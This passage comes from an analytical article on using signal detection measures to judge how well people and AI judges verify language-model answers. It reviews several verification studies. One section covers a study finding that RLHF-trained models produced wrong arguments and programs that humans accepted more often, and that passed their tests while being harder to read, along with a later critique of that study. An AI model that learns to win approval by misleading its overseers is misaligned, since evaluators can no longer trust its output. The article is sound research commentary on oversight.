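If the students split evenly between the formats, the 17-point loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error, while the 6-point gain on right answers is smaller than its standard error. The loss is probably real, but the gain could easily be chance, and without it highlights would not raise pooled accuracy at any share of wrong answers. By the same rough calculation, the difference in c is about twice its standard error, so the experiment is fair evidence that highlights made students more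 trusting. The difference in d′ is less than one standard error, so the experiment provides no evidence that highlights made answers easier to check.

Even the shift toward trust may come partly from the scoring. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect", on the grounds that someone who can't verify an answer in time has little confidence in it. A timeout therefore counted as a success if the answer was wrong and as an error if it was right. Students with plain text took longer, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would make them look more skeptical than they were.

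The paper doesn't give the number of timeouts, but even a modest number would change the comparison between plain text and highlights. Suppose one in ten plain-text verdicts was a timeout, equally often on right and wrong answers, and no highlighted verdict was. Among the verdicts students gave, plain text would then have an accuracy of 87.6% on right answers and 69.1% on wrong ones. It would be more accurate than highlights on both, with a d′ of 1.65 and a c of −0.33. Most of the difference in criterion would disappear, and the difference in sensitivity would double.

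Nguyen and colleagues also gave both formats to AI judges, using 500 responses, half of them correct. With highlights, accuracy changed in different directions for different judges. One judge's accuracy fell from 64% to 53% on correct answers and rose from 64% to 67% on wrong ones, while another's rose from 95% to 96% on correct answers and fell from 43% to 36% on wrong ones.

### Interactive explanations

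Readers can recalculate the highlighting experiment's result for any mix of correct and incorrect answers, but they can't do this for a study that reports only a single pooled figure. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared plain step-by-step text with three interactive formats. One showed the text a step at a time with coloured variables, one rewrote it as simple program code, and one drew it as a graph, with quantities as nodes and operations as links between them.

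The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates, excluded four whose average times were very short or very long, and analysed the remaining 125. Each student saw ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one format, with no time limit per problem. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Students who rejected a solution also had to say which step was wrong.

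Pooled accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with the graph. But a student who rejected all ten solutions without reading them would have scored 90%, better than the average in any format. A format that only made students more suspicious could have raised the score.

The weighted average shows how much the pooled figures can settle. With *w* = 0.9,

accuracy on wrong answers = (pooled accuracy − 0.1 × accuracy on right answers) ÷ 0.9.

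Accuracy on right answers must lie between 0 and 100%, and putting in these two extremes gives a range for accuracy on wrong answers.

| Format | Pooled accuracy | Possible accuracy on wrong answers | Correct step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 70.6–81.7% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 78.4–89.6% | 79.3% |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.6–91.7% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 84.0–95.1% | 85.2% |

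The range for the graph lies entirely above the range for plain text, so in this sample, students with the graph caught more of the wrong solutions than students with plain text, however they judged the right ones. The ranges for the other two formats overlap with the range for plain text, so the pooled figures alone don't show whether students with those formats also caught more.

The pooled figures are compatible with any accuracy on right answers, so they can't show whether sensitivity improved. Suppose students with plain text accepted 90% of the right solutions. They must then have rejected 71.7% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.85. If students with the graph accepted only 77% of the right solutions, they must have rejected 86.6% of the wrong ones, and their d′ was also 1.85. On these assumptions, the graph would have made students more skeptical without improving their sensitivity.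 If 10% of the answers were wrong instead of 90%, the same acceptance and rejection rates would give a pooled accuracy of 88% with plain text and 78% with the graph.

The gap between 90% and 77% would amount to only about four verdicts, because each student saw one right solution and each format therefore had about 31 verdicts on right solutions. An appendix to the paper charts the results for correct solutions in each format, but the text gives no percentages for them, and there were too few verdicts to settle the matter. The same appendix reports no significant difference between formats for any of the nine individual error types, which is unsurprising with about 31 verdicts per format on each.

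The error-location results are better evidence that the graph helps. Students named the faulty step 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text. Each solution had four to seven steps, so a student who rejected one without finding the error would guess the right step at most about a quarter of the time. If the graph had only made students reject more solutions and guess the step, the rate could have risen to about 75% at most, even if they had rejected every wrong solution. This assumes the percentages are shares of all wrong solutions. If they are shares of only the rejected ones, extra guesses would have lowered the rate.

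Skepticism could still explain some of the improvement. A student with plain text may have doubted the step with the error but accepted the solution anyway, whereas a more skeptical student would have reported the doubt. The location rate is good evidence that the graph helps people find real errors, but it does not measure how often students with the graph saw errors in correct solutions, so their rate of false rejections is unknown.

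Zhou and colleagues conclude that interactive formats promote more appropriate reliance on AI reasoning. That conclusion also needs evidence about right answers, because someone who rejects sound reasoning isn't relying on it appropriately. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions, and explain that matching the nine error types with nine correct solutions would have required 18 problems and tired the students. They could have kept to ten problems by showing each student five correct solutions and a different selection of five error types.

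The paper's statistics also need some caution because three different measures (accuracy, error location and response time) have the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), which is very unlikely. Separate comparisons of the graph with plain text were significant for accuracy (p = 0.003) and error location (p < 0.001).

### Precision and false trust

Some studies report precision, the fraction of accepted answers that are right, which by Bayes' rule also depends on the share of wrong answers. In the highlighting experiment, precision was 65% with highlights and 74% with plain text. If only 10% of the answers were wrong, the same error rates would give 94% and 96%. A study with few wrong answers can therefore report high precision for a judge who accepts nearly half of the wrong answers.

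When two formats face the same mix of right and wrong answers, changing that mix can reverse their order on pooled accuracy but not on precision. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds before judging, (1 − *w*) ÷ *w*, multiplied by the acceptance rate for right answers and divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Changing the mix multiplies these odds by the same factor for both formats. With 10% wrong answers, highlights would have higher pooled accuracy but lower precision, because they lead students to accept more of the right answers but also a larger proportion of the wrong ones.

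"False trust" figures can be just as misleading as pooled accuracy unless researchers say what they divided by. Dividing the number of accepted wrong answers by all wrong answers gives the false acceptance rate, which in the highlighting experiment was 45% with highlights and 28% with plain text. Dividing by all verdicts gives 23% and 14%, which would fall to 4.5% and 2.8% at the same false acceptance rates if only 10% of answers were wrong. Dividing by all accepted answers gives a figure that would also fall. If studies have different shares of wrong answers, comparing them on either of the last two measures can make the more gullible judges look safer.

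### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the mix by giving accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong answers equal weight. A closely related measure is Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests:

J = accuracy on right answers + accuracy on wrong answers − 1.

J is also the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It is 0 for a judge who accepts both equally often and 1 for a perfect judge. Since J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, J and balanced accuracy always rank judges in the same order. In the highlighting experiment, J was 0.39 with highlights and 0.51 with plain text.

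Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing AI judges. In their example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other responses. Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. Judge B had higher pooled accuracy, 90% to judge A's 85%, but a judge that never reported a violation would have had 91.7%. Judge B also had a higher F1, a common measure that combines precision with the fraction of violations caught. Judge A had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to judge B's 75%.

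They prefer J because it measures how faithfully a judge preserves differences between AI models. Suppose researchers score each model by the fraction of its answers that a judge accepts. If one model is right 10 percentage points more often than another, their scores will differ by only 10 × J points. A judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks the difference to 6 points, and a judge with a J of zero removes it.

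Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that ranked the models best, compared with 68% for pooled accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's rates at random from 0 to 100%, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Real candidates are seldom that bad, so the advantage of balanced accuracy could be larger or smaller among them.

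Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers, but it equals pooled accuracy when 50% of answers are wrong, so using it amounts to choosing that share. The format with the higher balanced accuracy can therefore produce more errors in use if wrong answers are rare there. The comparison of highlights with plain text would be an example if the students' error rates held. Researchers who know the share of wrong answers in the intended use should also calculate pooled accuracy at that share.

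Balanced accuracy also does not separate sensitivity from criterion. If highlights had changed only the criterion, from −0.11 to −0.45, with d′ still at 1.39, balanced accuracy would have fallen from 75.5% to 73.5%. It fell to 69.7%, so about a third of the drop corresponds to the shift toward trust and the rest to the lower d′.

### Correcting the scores an AI judge gives

Researchers often want to know what share of a model's answers are wrong. They have an AI judge read the answers, and they report the fraction it accepts as the model's accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this raw score can be from the true accuracy and how to correct it.

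Their main example is a judge with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, the same rates as the invented judge in the original format. If a fraction θ of a model's answers is right, the judge accepts 90% of that fraction and 30% of the rest, so on average

raw score = 0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6 × θ.

A model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. This judge overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates those that are right more often. At 75%, the false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. In general, they cancel out when the model's true accuracy θ equals the false acceptance rate divided by the sum of the two error rates.

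Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

corrected score = (raw score − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate).

The denominator is Youden's J. The hypothetical judge accepted 78 of 100 answers, so the corrected score is (78% − 30%) ÷ 0.6 = 80%, which is the true figure. On the set with 80 wrong answers, the judge accepted 42, and the correction gives 20%, also the true figure.

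The correction also shows how a change of format can distort a ranking of AI models. In the new format, the invented judge accepts 80% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. The raw score of a model that is right 80% of the time would fall from 78% to 67%, even though its answers had not changed and the judge's sensitivity was about the same.

Researchers have to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the AI judge have assessed. The uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the corrected score, and dividing by J magnifies it. For the judge above, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 calibration examples are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 points when the raw score is 30%. This is an unusually easy case. A raw score of 30% implies that the model is never right, so the interval is short partly because it can't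 extend below zero. By the same formula, a raw score of 70% would require more than 500 examples, split equally between right and wrong answers.

The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't require the calibration set to have the same share of wrong answers as the test set, which is its main advantage over several alternatives. One common alternative measures how much the judge overrates the calibration answers and subtracts that amount from the raw score. If half of the calibration answers are right, the judge above scores them at 60%, which is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from a raw score of 78% gives 68%, but the true accuracy is 80%. The two sets need different adjustments because the judge's net error depends on the share of wrong answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 80% because it uses only the judge's two error rates.

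The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the calibration set and the test set. A stronger model may make subtler mistakes that the judge accepts more often, and Collot and colleagues point out that AI judges can favour answers from related models. Suppose the judge above accepts 40% of a new model's wrong answers instead of 30%. If 80% of the model's answers are right, the raw score will be correct at 80%, but the correction will raise it to 83%.

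Using an AI judge also isn't always worthwhile, because researchers could spend the same human effort on assessing the test answers directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected score is more precise than direct human assessment, assuming that the AI judge can read an unlimited number of answers. A judge with equal error rates on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time, and at that accuracy the corrected score is more precise only when about half of the answers are correct. With better judges, it is more precise over a wider range of shares of correct answers. With the judge whose error rates are 30% and 10%, it is never more precise.

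None of the seven AI judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met it either. The judges there had to predict which of two models' responses people had chosen as better. On AlpacaEval, where the judge's task was easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected score to be more precise than human assessment alone.

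## Telling better discrimination from a shift toward trust or skepticism

When a new format changes a judge's verdicts, the direction of change in each error rate often shows whether the judge has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge who only moves the threshold for accepting answers accepts more of both kinds or fewer of both, so one error rate rises as the other falls. If both error rates fall, a threshold shift alone can't explain the change.

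| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Better | Could have moved either way |
| Rises | Rises | Worse | Could have moved either way |
| Falls | Rises | Better, worse or unchanged | Toward skepticism |
| Rises | Falls | Better, worse or unchanged | Toward trust |

If one error rate changes and the other stays the same, sensitivity has changed too.

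The top two rows apply even if the bell curves differ in width, but only if the judge's threshold stays steady. The judge with d′ = 1 who was very trusting for half of a session and very skeptical for the other half accepted 38% of wrong answers and rejected 38% of right ones. If a new format only steadied that judge's threshold at c = 0, both error rates would fall to 31%, even though the judge would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

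Interpreting the bottom two rows requires a model of how large a rise in one error rate cancels a given fall in the other. For example, the invented judge's false acceptance rate fell from 30% to 15% in a new format. Under the equal-variance model, d′ would have stayed at 1.81 if the false rejection rate had risen from 10% to 22%. A new false rejection rate below 22% therefore means better discrimination, and a rate above 22% means worse.

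A different model gives a very different break-even point. Suppose the judge looks for definite flaws, finds them in two-thirds of wrong answers, and rejects 10% of the remaining answers out of general caution. This judge also accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. To reduce false acceptances to 15% through caution alone, the judge would have to reject 55% of right answers. If the new format's false rejection rate were 40%, the judge would have got worse at telling answers apart according to the bell-curve model, but better according to the flaw-finding model.

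### Explanations for people who can't check the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested five formats on high-school graduates, with 25 participants per format. The participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They knew some science but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

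One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not. A separate model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations afterwards. The table gives the acceptance rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

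| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They base this on the pattern test, describing the two-sided explanation as the only format in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone.

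The paper's own figures contradict this. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, people who read the summary accepted more of the right answers (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer of the wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%). People who read the trace accepted many more right answers (75%) and practically the same proportion of wrong ones (54%), so their sensitivity was also higher. If the trace had only made people more trusting, those who accepted 75% of right answers would have accepted about 70% of wrong ones.

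Calling traces persuasive fits better when they are compared with two-sided explanations. Trace readers accepted about seven percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. If readers of two-sided explanations kept the same sensitivity but were trusting enough to accept 75% of right answers, they would accept about 55% of wrong ones, almost exactly as trace readers did. The two formats therefore differ in criterion but hardly in sensitivity. The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. It is also nearly the same for both formats, at 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided explanation.

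The study is too small to rank the formats. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, so the difference between two has a standard error of about 0.26. Compared with the answer alone, d′ is 1.6 standard errors higher with the trace and 1.5 higher with the two-sided explanation. The average d′ for all four explanation formats, 0.48, is also only about 1.6 standard errors above the answer alone. The shifts toward trust with the trace and the one-sided explanation are uncertain too, at 1.6 and 1.8 standard errors. These calculations treat all verdicts as independent, but each person gave eight of them and half of the problems were the same for everyone.

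Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations and 61.7% with traces. On problems they could not solve, the study's main focus, accuracy was 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 58.9% with traces.

After each verdict, participants also said whether the AI's reasoning helped them understand how it reached its answer. Their responses are better evidence for the worry about traces. The published percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the counts.

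| Format and reader's rating | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Two-sided, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Two-sided, not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

People who called a trace helpful accepted almost every answer and barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones (d′ = 0.20). When they called it unhelpful, d′ was 0.82. With two-sided explanations, d′ was higher when people called the explanation helpful (0.71) than when they called it unhelpful (0.05). A reader's sense of having understood may therefore be a poor guide to how well they judged the answer when they read a trace, and a better guide when they read a two-sided explanation. But people gave the rating after their verdict, so some may have called a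 trace unhelpful because they had just rejected the answer.

It is also unclear how much information a two-sided explanation contains. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons for doubt were possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, with no evidence that the AI had made them. Such a list can accompany any answer, and by itself it gives the reader more reason to doubt correct and incorrect answers alike.

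### Warnings, uncertain words and withheld answers

Some formats for AI advice are meant to make people less ready to follow it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three of them in an experiment with 400 people. One added a sentence asking the reader to verify the information. Another shaded in red or pink the words the model had given a low probability. The third left out the answer, so readers had to work out what the advice implied.

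Participants answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's advice, which was often deliberately wrong, and answered again. Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice. On the logic questions, accepting the advice meant switching to it.

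| Format, logic questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words shaded | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

All three formats reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Shading uncertain words and leaving out the answer also reduced acceptance of right advice. This is the mixed pattern, and both formats moved people toward skepticism. Only the warning also reduced rejection of right advice.

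The paper measures appropriate reliance with the ratio in the table, which is the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the acceptance rate for wrong advice. This ratio is a poor measure of discrimination because it rises when people become more skeptical, even when discrimination stays the same. For a judge whose d′ stays at 1, it rises from about 1.3 at c = −1 to 4.6 at c = 1. The flaw favours formats that discourage reliance, yet only one of the three improved the ratio significantly over plain advice, and only on the logic questions. This makes the paper's main conclusion, that such formats generally fail to improve appropriate reliance, more convincing.

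The jar estimates show the flaw. If any movement toward the AI's number counts as accepting it, people with plain advice accepted 91% of good advice and 85% of bad advice. When the advice left out the final calculation, they accepted 67% and 57%. The ratio of good to bad advice accepted rose from 1.07 to 1.18, but d′ fell slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26. The criterion moved from −1.19 to −0.31, so nearly the whole effect was a shift toward skepticism. If only a move of more than half the distance to the AI's number counts, leaving out the calculation looks worse, because d′ was zero, compared with 0.56 for plain advice.

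The warning's success on the logic questions may be due to chance. Each format had only about 170 usable verdicts on those questions, and the gain in d′ is roughly 1.6 standard errors. The warning was the same sentence on every piece of advice, so it couldn't indicate which advice was wrong. It could have improved discrimination by making people check more carefully, but of the three formats, it added the least to the time people spent on the advice. The experiment had only two logic questions, so something particular to either one could also have produced the result.

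The d′ values in the table also measure something narrower than the ability to judge an answer. On the logic questions, right advice counts only if the participant had first got the question wrong, whereas wrong advice also went to people who had got it right and so had a good reason to reject it. Everyone gave a first answer before seeing any format, so this affects all four formats alike and matters less when comparing them.

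### Answers trained to win approval

Training can also change how hard an AI model's answers are to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the main model to score well on it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether this makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing.

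The researchers had people judge answers a model gave before and after such training. In the main task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each choice. They ran this task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. In another task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

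After training, false acceptances on the reading task rose by almost the same amount under both reward models, 24.1 and 23.5 points. Total error rose by 15.6 points under the task-specific reward model but by only 7.4 under the general one. Part of this gap comes from how judges treated correct answers. The paper's text doesn't give false rejection rates, but it includes enough information to estimate how they changed.

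Approval is the proportion of all answers that people accept, so it consists of right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted. Total error consists of right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted. Subtracting approval from error cancels the wrong answers and leaves right answers rejected minus right answers accepted. If training doesn't change the share of right answers, then

change in false rejection rate = (change in error − change in approval) ÷ (2 × share of right answers).

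The share of right answers was about half on the reading task and about a third on the programming task, and it barely changed.

| Task and reward model | False acceptance rate | Total error | Change in approval | Estimated change in false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points | about +10 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points | about −2 points |
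| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points | about 0 |

Under the task-specific reward model, both error rates rose, so people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower sensitivity). On the programming task, false acceptances rose and false rejections hardly changed, so sensitivity fell there too.

The general reward model produced the mixed pattern, so interpreting its results requires the bell curves. Before training, the error rates imply a d′ of about 0.47. If people had only become more trusting, with d′ unchanged, then by the point where they accepted 70% of wrong answers they would have rejected 16% of right ones, for a total error of 43%. The actual total error was 48%, close to guessing, and d′ was about 0.1. So sensitivity fell here too, and people also became more trusting.

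These estimates are approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, while the total error covers all questions. They also counted a judge who was exactly 50% confident as rejecting the answer, which could inflate false rejections.

The total error under the task-specific reward model was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. Because half of the answers were right, an error rate above 50% means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

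Training could lower sensitivity by producing wrong programs that students' tests are less likely to catch. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs often passed all three to five of the student's tests, and they were also harder to read.

Later work casts doubt on the cause of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training on the reading task had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward arguments only for sounding correct.

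When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward model raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges, or retrain with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. Their result undermines the claim that ordinary training of this kind makes models misleading, but it doesn't change the human error rates already measured. It may even help explain them. A model that picks an answer with little of the evidence it needs and then argues for it fluently will probably argue about equally well for right and wrong answers, so a judge has little basis for telling them apart.

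### When wrong answers look better than right ones

Judges can also do worse than chance because of how researchers choose the questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) wanted factual questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. They tried 32 two-choice questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. About half do.

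In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight of these questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right four times and wrong four times. Theta's replies came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Accepting a reply here means giving the same answer as Theta.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
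| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, so d′ is negative. In the two-curve model, the curve for wrong answers is centred above the curve for right answers. The choice of questions would produce this reversal. If most people lean toward the wrong answer before they see Theta's, they will find Theta more believable when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues say the reversal probably comes from their materials and doesn't generalise.

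If the researchers had chosen questions that most people get right, the same participants might well have had a positive d′. The absolute values in the table are therefore a poor measure of how well people judge AI answers. Comparisons between the formats are more reliable, because the researchers assigned formats to questions at random. The size of a format's effect could still depend on the questions, since evidence that corrects false beliefs can help more on questions like these, where such beliefs are more common.

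Sources reduced both kinds of error compared with the answer alone, so the pattern test alone shows better discrimination. The gain in d′ is 0.49, about three standard errors. The links, which the researchers found to be generally accurate, gave people information that could contradict Theta. People opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When they did, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.57. When they didn't, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may arise because more careful participants clicked more often.

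Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The criterion fell by 0.25, again about three standard errors, while d′ rose from −0.33 to −0.17, only about one standard error. That rise is not good evidence that explanations made errors easier to see, especially since people accepted more of the wrong answers with them. When people already had sources, adding an explanation also raised acceptance of both kinds of answer and barely changed d′.

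Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a usable clue because they contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" and then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often one would lead people to reject a right answer.

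### Better-looking answers and lower standards

A shift toward trust, like the one explanations produced in this experiment, may occur because the format makes every answer look more correct or because it leads judges to require less evidence before accepting an answer. Error rates can't distinguish between these two causes.

In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) used the Müller-Lyer illusion to demonstrate the problem. In this illusion, a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the tails at its ends point. They simulated observers who judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). The observers' impressions of length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and they said "long" whenever an impression exceeded 6 cm.

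Without the illusion, such an observer calls 80% of long lines and 20% of short lines "long". If the tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer and the observer still says "long" above 6 cm, the rates rise to 93% and 43%. An observer who sees every line at its true length but says "long" above 5.2 cm has the same rates. In both cases, d′ stays at 1.67 and c falls from 0 to −0.67. The illusion changes what people see, but it affects only c, which many researchers interpret as a measure of decision strategy.

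Since c measures the threshold's position relative to the two curves, raising both curves by 0.8 cm changes c by the same amount as lowering the threshold by 0.8 cm. Similarly, if a format adds an amount *s* to the judge's impression of every answer and the judge's threshold is *t*, the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers depend only on *t* − *s*. The shift toward trust with highlighted reasoning could therefore reflect more favorable impressions, a lower threshold, or both.

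Neither change makes answers easier to check, because the distance between the curves stays the same. A judge could have reached the new error rates in the old format by accepting answers more readily. A format improves discrimination only if it affects right and wrong answers differently, as sources did in the experiment with Theta.

Witt and colleagues add that the ambiguity arises only when a manipulation shifts both curves. In an experiment where people report whether a faint signal is present, changing how the signal looks may not affect the trials without a signal, and in that case it changes d′. When people judge AI answers, though, a fluent explanation can make both right and wrong answers look better, which would shift both curves.

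Experts disagree about how to interpret such shifts. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes a person who presses a button on seeing a faint light. After the experimenter introduces a fine for each missed light, the person reports more lights, both real and imagined. The paper reports that about two-thirds of the consciousness researchers who considered this case thought the person would not actually see the light more often. *Who's afraid of response bias?*, however, argues that a fixation on avoiding criterion effects can itself mislead research on conscious experience.

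The cause of a shift matters to anyone who wants to reverse it. If judges have lowered their standards, for instance because they assume that an AI that explains itself has been careful, then instructions or incentives to be stricter address the cause. If the format instead makes every answer look better, judges may believe they are applying the same standard as before and see no reason to adopt the stricter one needed to return to their old error rates.

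Research on animals suggests one possible way to separate the causes of bias. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* points out that two conditions can be enough if researchers know how the biases in them are related. For example, researchers can mix the conditions at random and give the animal no reward-based reason to use a different threshold in each. If the animal uses the same threshold in both, any difference in bias between them comes from how things look to it.

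The experiment with Theta came close to this design, since each person saw all the formats in random order for the same flat payment. Participants' ratings seem to support the idea that explanations made every answer look better. With an explanation, the average rating of how well Theta justified its answer rose from 2.6 to 5.5 out of 7 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. But an answer with no explanation offers no justification to rate, so the low scores without one are weak evidence of how correct the answer looked.

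Other comments suggest a change of standard. Twenty-eight participants wrote that they went against Theta's answer when it came without an explanation, and one said the missing explanation made it "too hard to trust". People can see which format they are getting and may hold bare answers to a stricter standard, even when nobody pays them to. Both causes could have contributed, and the acceptance rates would be the same whichever contributed more.

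## Acceptance and rejection bias in AI judges

Calculating d′ and c requires only a judge's verdicts on answers already known to be right or wrong, so the method works for both AI and human judges. A language model is in some ways easier to study because it can judge the same answer many times with no memory of its earlier verdicts, and researchers can often measure how strongly it favored each verdict. But small changes to the prompt, such as reordering the options, can change its verdicts a great deal.

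### Repeated runs, wordings and readable scores

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a judge's log-odds for "accept" over "reject" are 2 at a temperature of 1, it accepts the answer 88% of the time at that temperature, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. Researchers who compare formats should therefore keep the temperature fixed.

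Repeated runs average out this randomness, but they can't replace a larger set of answers. In their study of reasoning traces, discussed below, Chen and colleagues ran every prompt three times. MiniMax M2.5 changed its verdict between runs in 17% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 1%, so its second and third runs added almost no information.

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether a judge changes after it has checked and repaired a different solution earlier in the same conversation. Three models checked worked solutions to mathematics problems, eight times each and under five wordings of the instructions. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, the earlier repair lowered false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording.

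Testing only one wording would have been misleading on some details. In one variant, the model checked the earlier solution and restated its findings without repairing anything. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this variant lowered false rejections by 0.9 points under the main wording, which could easily be chance, and by more than 3 points under each of the other four wordings.

Compared with having no earlier exchange, c moved toward trust in all 15 combinations. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of these shifts remained significant, but no change in d′ did. However, Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that this contrast is partly built into the measures. The formula for c halves its sum of z values, so the standard error of d′ is exactly twice that of c if the two acceptance rates come from separate sets of answers. A study of human or model judges can therefore easily detect a shift of 0.3 in c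 but miss an equally large change in d′.

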